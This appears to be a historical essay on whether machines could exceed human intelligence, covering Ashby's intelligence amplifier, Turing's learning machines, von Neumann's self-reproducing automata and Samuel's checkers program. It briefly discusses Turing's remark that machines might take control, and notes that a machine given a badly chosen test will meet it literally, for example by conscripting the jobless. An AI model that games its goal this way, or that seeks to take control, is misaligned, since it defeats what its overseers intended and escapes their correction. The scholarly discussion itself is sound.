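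The right side of Ashby's graph is empty because of how IQ is scaled, so the graph doesn't show what he wanted it to show. An IQ measures how a person compares with other people. Wechsler tested a sample of adults, set their average score at 100, and spaced the scale so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and fewer than three billion people were alive in 1956. The scale therefore guarantees that hardly anyone will ever score 200, however clever people are. Ashby's graph ran to 400, so half of it was bound to be blank. If a much cleverer species scaled its own test the same way, its average member would also have an IQ of 100, and the right side of its graph would be just as empty.

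Later research made the weakness plainer. James Flynn reported in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) that performance on these tests had risen by 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Psychologists still argue over whether people became more intelligent or only better at tests. Test publishers reset the average to 100 from time to time, so the same score can stand for different performances in different decades. The IQ of a million is also meaningless, because the scale has no true zero. A person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as clever as one with 70, so multiplying a score by ten thousand makes no sense. Ashby's arithmetic works for the workman's muscles because horsepower can be multiplied.

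The comparison with Watt still has some force without the graph, because it shows that the limits of a person's body don't limit what he can set in motion. But the coal Watt relied on already existed, and it isn't obvious that nature contains a similar store of intelligence. Ashby thought that chance supplied endless possible answers and that a machine could do the selecting, so his case depends on whether that method works. He also imagined a different outcome from Turing. Ashby's brain-worker chooses the problems for his amplifier, much as a stoker can stop the factory by no longer shovelling, whereas Turing's machines talk among themselves and end up in charge.

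### The argument in steps

Taken together, Turing's and Ashby's remarks amount to roughly this argument, though neither of them wrote it down in this form.

1. Human thinking is a physical process in the brain, and a digital computer with enough memory and speed could reproduce its results.
2. So some possible program would match human thinking.
3. Human thinking has limits, and many of them come from the way people are built, such as how much they can hold in mind, how fast they work and how long they live.
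4. The builders of a machine that matched a person could loosen these limits, for example with a larger memory or faster parts, without losing what made it a match.
5. A thinker with looser limits would think better about at least some important matters, and no worse about the rest.
6. So a machine could exceed human intelligence.

Most objections, including Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, were to the claim that a computer could reproduce the results of human thinking. Someone who accepts that claim has few ways left to deny that machines could exceed human limits. They could say that humans happen to have reached the highest possible level of intelligence. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since natural selection favoured brains that were small enough for birth and did not use too much energy, and nothing suggests that this produced the best possible thinker. Or they could say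 that extra memory, speed and time would make no difference to thinking. This is a more serious reply, since Turing and Ashby seem to have thought it obvious that these things would help, and neither argued for it.

Ashby's graph was the only evidence either of them offered for the claim about human limits. Psychologists at the time were collecting better evidence by measuring people in units that don't depend on comparison with other people, such as digits remembered or mistakes made.

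### What psychologists found about human limits

George Miller, then at Harvard, brought together the best-known measurements in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). In one experiment, listeners heard single tones of different pitch and identified each by number. They hardly ever confused four tones or fewer, but often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones were added, listeners conveyed no more than about 2.5 bits of information, the same as someone who could identify only about six tones without error.

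Miller also reported that people who heard a list once, at one item a second, could repeat about nine binary digits or about five words drawn from a set of a thousand. Each word carries about ten bits, so the five words carried about fifty bits, compared with nine for the digits. Miller inferred that this kind of memory holds a limited number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains. The psychologist Sidney Smith learned to turn groups of binary digits into single numbers, which let him repeat about forty binary digits.

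In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and put the limit nearer to four chunks. But training can help people get round the limit. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon describe a student who practised on random digits for more than 230 hours. The number of digits he could repeat rose from 7 to 79, largely because he remembered groups of them as running times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

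These results support the claim that people have limits which engineers need not copy. The Manchester computer of 1950 could hold its 165,000 digits as soon as an operator entered them. People also have a very large long-term memory, so this isn't a comparison of whole memories. But loosening a limit does not necessarily improve thinking. The student could hold eleven times as many digits as before, but this did not help him remember letters.

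In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared trained judges with formulas, which are much simpler than a computer. He gathered between sixteen and twenty studies, depending on how strictly one counts, in which both had predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In one study, by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students at Minnesota after interviewing them and reading their files. The formula used only the student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. Among the men, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.45 with their later grades, compared with 0.35 for the counsellors' predictions. Among the women, the two did about equally well. Across all the studies, the formula equalled or beat the experts in all but one.

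Of the three bodies of work, Meehl's has held up best. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that formulas and other mechanical rules were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. The rules did substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, and the experts did so in at most 16 per cent. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to individual clinicians' diagnoses and found that a clinician's formula was usually more accurate than the clinician, probably because it applied the same method without lapses.

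A formula with two numbers in it doesn't match human intelligence, and people had to decide which numbers to use. Meehl illustrated what such a formula lacks with one that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. If we then hear that he has broken his leg, anyone would overrule the formula, because it doesn't take broken legs into account. This is close to Dreyfus's problem of relevance. Meehl's evidence shows that people are poor at weighing several pieces of evidence consistently, and that a machine can do this part of thinking better without being able to do the rest.

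Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is often mentioned alongside these findings, but it is theoretical and contains no measurements. Economists commonly assumed that a person knows all his options, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Simon objected that nobody has the knowledge or computing power to do this. He suggested that people instead decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. For example, a man selling his house sets a price each day. If he gets an offer above it, he sells; otherwise he keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. This view of choice became known as bounded rationality.

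Experimenters supplied some of the missing evidence much later. Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), asked people to choose between amounts of money written as sums that took some effort to work out. Most went through them one at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough. Such shortcuts don't always reduce accuracy much. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), tested a rule for guessing which of two German cities is larger. The rule used only the best clue that distinguished the cities, and did about as well as methods that combined all the clues.

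However, the limit Simon described also applies to machines. No computer can examine every possible game of chess, so a chess program has to stop searching at some point and settle for a good move, though a faster machine can search further first. The evidence from psychology therefore supports the view that machines need not have the same limits as people, but it doesn't suggest that they would have none.

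### Forecast, irony or satire

Historians disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remark that machines would take control. They can't check his tone, because The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook reports that only the scripts of his broadcasts survive, not the recordings. Copeland, who edited the scripts, calls the remark "comic-strip stuff", but says it shows how well Turing understood what a universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny.

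*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, presents Turing as a sane voice amid hysteria who made fun of both those who feared thinking machines and those who expected paradise from them. It takes his mention of *Erewhon*, a satire, as a sign that he was being ironic, and notes that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the post joins the mention of *Erewhon*, which comes from *A Heretical Theory*, to a passage about pigs and rats from *Can Digital Computers Think?*. It also cuts the "remote" quotation short. Turing called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote", and added that it "can give us anxiety".

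Turing's joke about pigs and rats is also an argument. He said that either animal might in theory supersede us, and that this was hardly controversial. We don't worry about it because we have lived with them for so long and they haven't become much cleverer, so we feel that it would take millions of years if it happened at all. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

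In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) gives a third reading. He thinks Turing was writing satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals in powerful positions. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. In the 1947 lecture, Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards. He expected the machine to replace both in time, but warned that the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In 1949 he told The Times that a machine might eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the intellect, even in writing sonnets, though another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better. The British Medical Journal commented that he probably did not mean this too seriously, but Denis Williams, a friend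 from Cambridge, remembered that Turing often mixed joking and earnestness. In *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Gonçalves similarly treats parts of the imitation game as a half-serious reply to critics.

Turing made fun of intellectuals often enough to support Gonçalves on that point. Gonçalves also suggests that Turing hoped learning machines would spread power more evenly through society, but there is much less evidence for this. He relies partly on Newman's recollection of a joke about proud owners who would repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning. The joke suggests that Turing imagined individuals owning the machines, but it is hardly a political programme. And when Turing said that thinking machines would humble us, he said "as a species", which is hard to read as meaning only professors and civil servants. He seems to have been serious about the machines even when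 he was joking about human vanity.

Even if Turing was joking when he said that machines would not die, the point is still a reason to think that they could learn more than a person can in a lifetime.

### Possible, but how likely and how soon?

The argument that a machine could exceed human intelligence includes no date for when one would. Turing guessed at dates separately, and his guesses varied. In 1950 he estimated that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. In May 1951 he thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to tell the two apart. In January 1952, when Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, he said "at least 100 years". Copeland points out that this last forecast seems to be about a more substantial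 success, which may explain part of the difference. Ashby wrote that people could start building his amplifier at once, but later in the same paper he wrote that there was a long way to go before one would be working.

The steps also do not show that such a machine is likely. A program that matches or exceeds human thinking may exist without people ever finding it. Turing agreed that the best objection to calling computers "electronic brains" was that nobody knew how to program them to behave like brains. He believed that someone would find a way, but said that this was only his opinion and that there was plenty of room for others. He also thought it possible that pigs would supersede us, which shows that an outcome can be possible without being likely. He took machines more seriously because he expected them to improve much faster than pigs, but in 1951 he had no measurements of how fast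 a machine could learn.

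## Can a machine do more than its designer put into it?

The argument that builders could loosen human limits assumes that a builder can give a machine abilities he lacks. Many people thought this impossible. They argued that a machine contains only what its makers put there, so it may calculate faster than they do but cannot be cleverer. This became the most contested point in the debate, and it goes back to a cautious remark about an unfinished machine.

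### Lovelace's remark and Hartree's use of it

Lovelace made the remark in the last of her notes on the Analytical Engine, while warning readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The Engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths, and its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

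Lovelace thought the Engine could calculate more accurately than people and produce results that surprised them, but she denied that it could find out for itself what to do. Its users didn't have to work out a formula beforehand, as long as they knew which operations to order. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for its irregularities, but their results agreed exactly for only 101 of them. She expected the Engine to eliminate the errors of calculation. People could even invent formulas arbitrarily and have the Engine produce results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, although she expected little more from this than "philosophical amusement".

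Hartree, who revived the remark in 1949, had built a differential analyser at Manchester and run calculations on ENIAC. Gonçalves writes in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that Hartree and Turing disagreed from 1946 to 1951 about what computers were for. Hartree valued their speed and expected people to use them in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing was more interested in biology and the mind, and thought computers might outperform people intellectually. Hartree used Lovelace's notes to play this idea down. The dispute included a charge that such ideas were part of a fashion for decrying human reason, which "leads straight to Nazism".

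The passage from Hartree that Turing quoted in 1950 is much milder. Hartree wrote that Lovelace's words did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or that could acquire a conditioned reflex and so begin to learn. He found the question exciting, and said only that the machines of her time did not seem to have this property. Turing fully agreed, and added that the Engine was a universal machine, so if any digital computer could think for itself, the Engine could imitate it, given enough storage, enough speed and the right program. Lovelace had seen no evidence that this was possible and had no obligation to claim it. Her remark described what people then knew how to do, but later writers treated it as a law about machines.

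### The teacher and the pupil

In his 1948 report, Turing considered the objection that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its creator's. He thought this was rather like giving a teacher the credit for his pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but he wouldn't claim the results unless he had told them to the pupil. He might foresee in broad outline what the pupil would do, but he wouldn't expect to foresee the details.

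The comparison with teaching answers part of the objection, since a teacher can enable a pupil to discover something the teacher doesn't know. But a pupil already has a mind, and a critic will say that a machine starts with nothing. Turing partly met this in 1950 by asking how anyone could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted in him by teaching. Anyone who says that machines never originate anything should be able to explain what people do when they originate something, but Lovelace's followers seldom tried.

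Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had been careless. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that this was only an assumption, and be astonished by the result. On its own this shows very little, since things without intelligence, such as a leaking pipe, can also surprise people. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from some creative act of his own and that the machine deserved no credit for it.

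Turing argued that people think machines cannot surprise us because they assume that a mind takes in all the consequences of a fact as soon as it takes in the fact. Nobody's mind works like this. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best first move, yet people who have known the rules all their lives don't know which move it is. Saying that a designer "put in" a result can therefore mean either that he set up something from which the result follows or that he knew the result. A fixed program that receives nothing from outside can produce only what its designer put in, in the first sense. This doesn't limit how clever the machine can be, because the designer may have no idea what follows from his own program. The objection relies on the second sense, in which he knows the result, and that is often false.

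### The child machine

Turing wanted machines that did more than work out consequences, partly for a practical reason. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the billion digits he thought a conversational program needed, if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a programmer could write something similar fairly easily.

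Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to what an animal inherits, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

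The simplest lessons would be rewards and punishments, like those given with the schoolmaster's two keys in the 1951 talk. In his 1948 report, Turing had described a machine on paper whose table of instructions was full of gaps. When the machine reached a gap, it filled it at random and acted on that choice. A pain signal from the teacher made it delete its recent choices, and a pleasure signal made it keep them permanently. By 1950 Turing had taught a child machine a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

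Turing noticed that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments is seriously limited, because the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher would therefore need a language as well. Turing imagined a machine with logic built in, which stores "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true" as established facts. From these it deduces the command, and it is designed to act on any command it has established.

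A critic may fairly say that a teacher who tells the machine facts and gives it orders is putting things in again. But a reasoner who has the facts still has to choose which of many permitted steps to take next, and Turing thought these choices distinguish a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The teacher might supply some rules for choosing, and the machine might arrive at others by itself by noticing which methods had worked.

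Some readers found it paradoxical that a machine could change its own rules, since its rules are supposed to specify what it will do whatever happens to it. Turing answered that only the less important rules change, and compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. The designer writes the permanent rules, which determine how experience will alter the rest, so he knows how the machine learns without knowing what it has learned. Turing therefore thought it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

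### A chess player better than its author

None of this proves that the pupil will overtake the teacher. Ashby took up that question in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, meetings in the United States where mathematicians, engineers and psychologists discussed cybernetics. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists the talk as four printed pages, and also lists a longer article that Ashby published the same year, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*

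A machine can do more than its designer simply by calculating more. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), an extract from an article by Shannon, had already observed that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, who could then weaken its play. A machine that looks further ahead than its author can beat him at chess much as a desk calculator beats him at long division. Ashby set such cases aside and asked whether a machine could come to have better judgement than its designer, not just more calculating power.

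Suppose that a mediocre chess player writes rules for a machine to choose its moves. The rules express his judgement, and he would often reject the best moves. If he believes that one should never give up the queen, his machine will never make a brilliant queen sacrifice, however fast it runs. As long as the machine gets its moves only from his rules, Lovelace's objection holds. Ashby concluded that some of the moves must come from a source independent of the designer's opinions, and he proposed a random one. Most random changes will make the machine play worse, so it has to test them in games and keep only those that lead to wins. Over many games, it could pick up good ideas that its designer would have forbidden.

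Ashby had no such chess player to show in 1952, so this was only an argument. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat Samuel, came later.

### Selection in two stages

Ashby's paper proposing an intelligence-amplifier extends the idea from chess to problems in general. He began by arguing that new ideas are easy to produce, because a long enough random sequence contains every answer. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, written in thirteen symbols from a set of fifty, amounts to about 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that if we read a molecule's left and right turns as binary digits, the molecules in each cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might write it too, but we don't call him a mathematician, because he would write cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as readily. As he learns mathematics, he stops writing the false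 versions, and so becomes less productive and more selective. Ashby thought people should admire a genius for choosing well among possibilities, not for generating them, which anyone can do.

If intelligence is selection, then building a machine more intelligent than its designer means building one that selects more than the designer did in building it. Ashby considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compared it to the argument a medieval engineer might have made that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because the coal releases far more energy when it burns than he uses to lift it.

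Ashby thought that selection could also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. The directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who then selects the staff. Ashby's most exact example is a man who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory. Since 50,000 is about 2 to the power 15.6, the man's one-bit choice has led to a selection of 15.6 bits.

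The arithmetic is right, but the example is poor. The man's choice was worth only one bit because he already knew two plumbers, which narrowed the whole directory down to two names. When he said "Green", he gave his secretary all the information she needed to find one entry in 50,000, and whoever compiled the directory had done the rest. Ashby explained that the size of a selection depends on what one selects from, so the same choice can count as one bit or as 15.6 bits. Some of the amplification therefore comes only from changing how one counts.

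His economic example is better. Someone asks for a way of organising society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. Naming these conditions takes little selection. They don't identify a particular organisation, and whoever names them may have no idea how to achieve them, so a machine that found a suitable organisation would be doing work nobody had done for it.

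The machine would work by what Ashby called selection by equilibrium. The designer connects the economy to a device that can come to rest only when his conditions hold. Until then, the device keeps disturbing the economy with changes from a random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube. When the conditions hold, it shuts off the random source and everything stays as it is. The whole system can settle only when both the economy and the device are at rest, so it can settle only in a state that satisfies the designer.

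Ashby had built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, each with a needle, and its goal was to keep all four needles steady at the centre. A bystander could set the connections however he liked. If the needles wandered, the machine switched to other settings, drawn from about 300,000 random combinations, until they came back and stayed. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work. The Homeostat therefore did find solutions that its designer hadn't put in, but they were solutions that he could easily have found himself with a little patience.

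He also proved a theorem, then wrote that the problem was solved "at least in principle". The theorem is weaker than this suggests. It shows that if the system settles, it will settle in a state that meets the goal, but it doesn't show whether the system will ever settle or how long that would take.

### How long the search would take

Ashby spent the second half of the paper on the waiting time. Suppose the answer to a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. A machine that had to test all 100^1000 combinations at one a second would need about 10^1993 years. Even a machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would take about 10^1981 years.

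But if the machine can settle each component separately, it tries at most a hundred values for the first, then a hundred for the second, and so on, which makes at most 100,000 trials. Similarly, a burglar can open a combination lock with a thousand dials in a day or so if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, but he will never open it if nothing happens until every dial is right.

Ashby also gave a lower limit on the number of tests. If each test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, the number of tests would equal the number of binary digits needed to write down the answer, which is about 6,644 in his example.

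| Way of searching | Number of trials | Time at one a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination | 100^1000 | about 10^1993 years |
| One component at a time | 100,000 | a little over a day |
| Halving the possibilities each time | about 6,644 | under two hours |

The answer therefore depends on the kind of problem. Ashby thought that social and economic problems would often break up into nearly independent parts, but he admitted that nobody had explored this adequately. His own examples were the best ratio of coal to oil, the yearly investment in heavy industry and the difference between skilled and unskilled wages, but the best choice for each probably depends on the others. He wrote that chess is hard because moving one piece by one square can change the value of the whole position. He thought this made it a misleading test for a mechanical brain, since small changes in most natural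 systems have small effects. An aircraft designer, for example, can usually improve a wing by gradual adjustment, except near critical speeds, where the airflow changes abruptly.

Ashby saw another difficulty. In his basic design the machine makes its trials on the real economy, and no country would put up with thousands of random reforms. He recommended searching in a model instead. Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune this way. In a few months, with pencil and paper, they worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to disturb Uranus, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. They could do this because they had Newton's laws, but nobody had comparably accurate laws for an economy. A machine that searches a bad model will find reforms that work in the model but may not work in the real economy.

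Ashby concluded only that the size of the worst case did not discredit his method, and that the possibility that it would work was "still open". This conclusion was reasonable, and much more modest than his talk of an IQ of a million.

### What randomness adds

Julian Bigelow, who had been chief engineer of John von Neumann's computer project at Princeton, and Jerome Wiesner, a communications engineer at MIT, raised a different objection at the Macy conference. They argued that randomness adds no information. Random numbers have nothing to do with chess, so if a machine plays better after using them, the improvement must have come from somewhere else. If it came from the designer's rules for keeping and dropping moves, Ashby has not shown that the machine goes beyond its designer.

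The engineers were right about randomness. A machine could try every possibility in order and would eventually find the same good ones. The Homeostat took its combinations from an existing table of random numbers, so they were already fixed when it ran. When Turing recommended a random element for learning machines, he gave an example that unintentionally supports the engineers. He imagined looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only such number is 81. A search that starts at 51 and goes up one at a time reaches it on the thirty-first try, while random guesses that may repeat themselves take 149 tries on average. Turing preferred random search for reasons of convenience. A teacher would probably be satisfied by many forms of behaviour, and a systematic search might begin in a large region that contained none of them. Random search also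 needs no record of what the machine has already tried.

The random source in Ashby's chess player serves only to produce moves without regard to what a mediocre player thinks of them. Any list of moves would do, as long as the designer hadn't left some out because of prejudice.

The information about which moves are good comes from the games. Each time the machine tries a change and then wins or loses, it gains information that came from neither the designer nor the random source. It learns slowly, because a win or a loss provides at most one bit, the same limit that Turing found for rewards and punishments. To select a 6,644-bit answer this way, a machine needs at least 6,644 results, and usually far more, because most trials fail and an expected failure provides very little information. But the total can exceed what the designer knew. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence,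 Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's papers in a later collection, the true designer of such a machine is the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

This answers Bigelow and Wiesner. A machine that learns from losing a game of chess gains something its designer didn't put in, so it escapes Lovelace's objection that a machine returns only what people have put into it. One might still object that everything in the machine came from something else, but if learning from the world doesn't count as originating anything, then people don't originate anything either. The introduction connects Ashby's question with the argument from design, an argument for God's existence which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. Darwin had explained how variation and selection could produce elaborate animals without a designer, and Ashby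 noted that his own method closely resembled natural selection.

Ashby's argument is limited because the designer must still supply the test. It's often much easier to recognise a solution than to find one. In chess, for example, the rules determine who has won, so a bad player can build a machine that learns from its results. But for some problems nobody knows how to recognise a good answer, so the machine has no basis for selecting one. A badly chosen test is worse, because the machine will satisfy it literally. A government could meet Ashby's target for unemployment by conscripting everyone without a job. Neither the three conditions he listed nor a random search would rule this out.

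### Von Neumann's threshold

Ashby's machine improves itself by trial and error. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given in 1948 and published in 1951, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine could also build another machine more complicated than itself. He first considered an objection, that if machine A builds machine B, A would seem to need a complete description of B and the equipment to read the description and carry it out. A must then be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. Yet animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones.

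To find out which was right, von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which large numbers of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, float around and a machine can pick them up and join them together. He then described three machines. The builder reads an instruction, which is itself a chain of parts, and constructs whatever it describes. The copier duplicates any instruction. The controller activates the builder to construct the machine described and the copier to duplicate the instruction, then puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

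Someone joins the builder, copier and controller into one machine, then inserts an instruction that describes that machine. The builder constructs a second machine, the copier duplicates the instruction, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the second machine. The result is an exact copy of the original, which can make further copies.

Von Neumann's machine uses the instruction in two ways. The builder follows it, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The instruction therefore has to describe only the three machines, which exist before anyone writes it. It doesn't have to contain a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene, and the copying to the duplication of genetic material when living cells multiply.

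The instruction can also describe an additional machine, which every copy will build along with its own offspring. If an accident alters that part of the instruction, the copies can still reproduce, and they pass on the alteration. Accidents to the rest of the instruction will usually stop the machine from reproducing. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

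Von Neumann's construction refutes the general claim that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes. It is a stronger result than Turing's comparison with the pupil because it shows how a machine could make something at least as complicated as itself, without assuming that the machine has a mind. The construction draws a good deal on Turing's universal machine, which also works from a description.

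Von Neumann's argument does not show where a better design would come from. He said that the builder can make something larger than itself only if someone supplies a correspondingly larger instruction. If a person writes that instruction, Lovelace's followers can say that the person put in all the added complication. Accidental changes to the instruction could add complication without a person, but most accidents do harm, and something has to select the few that help. Von Neumann's lecture describes no such selection. His argument and Ashby's are therefore incomplete without each other, because Ashby explained how a machine could select improvements and von Neumann explained how machines could pass them on.

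He also left the threshold vague. In lectures the next year he guessed that a machine made of reasonable parts would need at least millions of them to reach it, and said the matter would remain vague until someone properly defined complication. He wanted the word to mean how difficult a machine's purposeful activities are, but he was willing to count parts for want of a better measure. A machine with more parts is not necessarily more intelligent, so machines might grow more complicated in each generation and never become intelligent.

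Turing also proposed a threshold, but for ideas instead of parts. He wrote that a machine usually responds a little to an idea someone puts into it and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile below a certain size behaves the same way when a neutron enters it, but in a larger pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought that most human minds were below the critical size, and that a few could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same, but didn't claim to know. He called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

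Part of von Neumann's lecture suggests that people could not write the larger instruction. He accepted a proof by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that a network of simplified nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. But he doubted that anyone could complete the description for something as ordinary as seeing that two shapes are alike. It might take thousands or millions of volumes, and the simplest full description might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. If so, a designer who had to put everything in himself would never finish a machine that equalled him, let alone one that surpassed him. He would have to leave most of the work to learning or to some form of selection. Natural selection took billions of years to produce the human brain, but Turing expected to do it faster because an experimenter can see what went wrong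 and choose what to change next.

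## What learning programs showed, from checkers to the present

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, soon built the kind of learning machine that Ashby had only imagined, though for checkers rather than chess. He had a program playing in 1952, finished a version that learned in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

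### How Samuel's program chose its moves

Samuel picked checkers because the rules are simple but nobody can play by working out every possibility. He estimated that a complete analysis would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further when a capture was pending, up to twenty. Each score was a weighted sum of several terms. The most important term was the advantage in pieces, with a king counting as one and a half ordinary pieces. Others measured features such as mobility and control of the centre.

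Because the opponent would try to keep it from reaching the highest-scoring position, the program worked backwards from the final positions, assuming that it would choose the highest score at its own turns and that the opponent would choose the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +20 and −10, and another allows replies that lead to +5 and +3. The program plays the second move, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −10.

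### How it learned

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program saved the positions it met, together with their computed scores. If it later looked three moves ahead and reached a saved position, the saved score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Samuel also had to reduce each score slightly for every move it lay in the future. Otherwise, when the program had a won game, many moves led to winning scores and it had no basis for choosing the ones that finished the game. After saving about 53,000 positions, the program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and thought it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

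The other method changed the scoring formula. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score its formula had given a position with the score it later got by looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the formula had undervalued the position, so Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had favoured the position and less to the others. Beta kept the same formula throughout a game, then adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero, in case small changes had left it stuck with a mediocre formula. The formula used 16 of 38 terms at a time, and a term that repeatedly contributed least went to the back of the queue of unused terms.

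In the first series of 28 games, Alpha played extremely badly at first. Some fairly good amateurs who played it after the fourteenth game found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end Samuel thought it was close to a better-than-average player. It still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

An IBM 704 might have beaten a weak player by calculation alone, so the program's victory over Samuel doesn't by itself show that it had the better judgement Ashby required. Its improvement during those 28 games is better evidence. The program played badly at first, but it looked ahead in the same way throughout, so its improvement must have come from better weights. Samuel had not known what the weights should be, or even which terms should count in a player's favour.

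Samuel also supplied the rules, the method of looking ahead and the list of terms. He set the goal too, by specifying that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had specified that it was bad, he wrote, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. Some ideas that expert players seemed to use were missing from the list because Samuel could not define them, as Polanyi would have expected.

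### The program against strong players

Samuel had claimed only that the program could beat its programmer, but its public reputation soon went well beyond that. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM described as one of the foremost in the country. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. But Nealey did not win the state championship until 1966, and he had not played in any of the major national events.

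Schaeffer had Chinook analyse the game. It was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he gave the machine a king for nothing. Nine moves later the machine blundered and gave him a chance to draw, but he missed it. Nealey wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending "without one misstep", and that no human being had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and the other five were draws.

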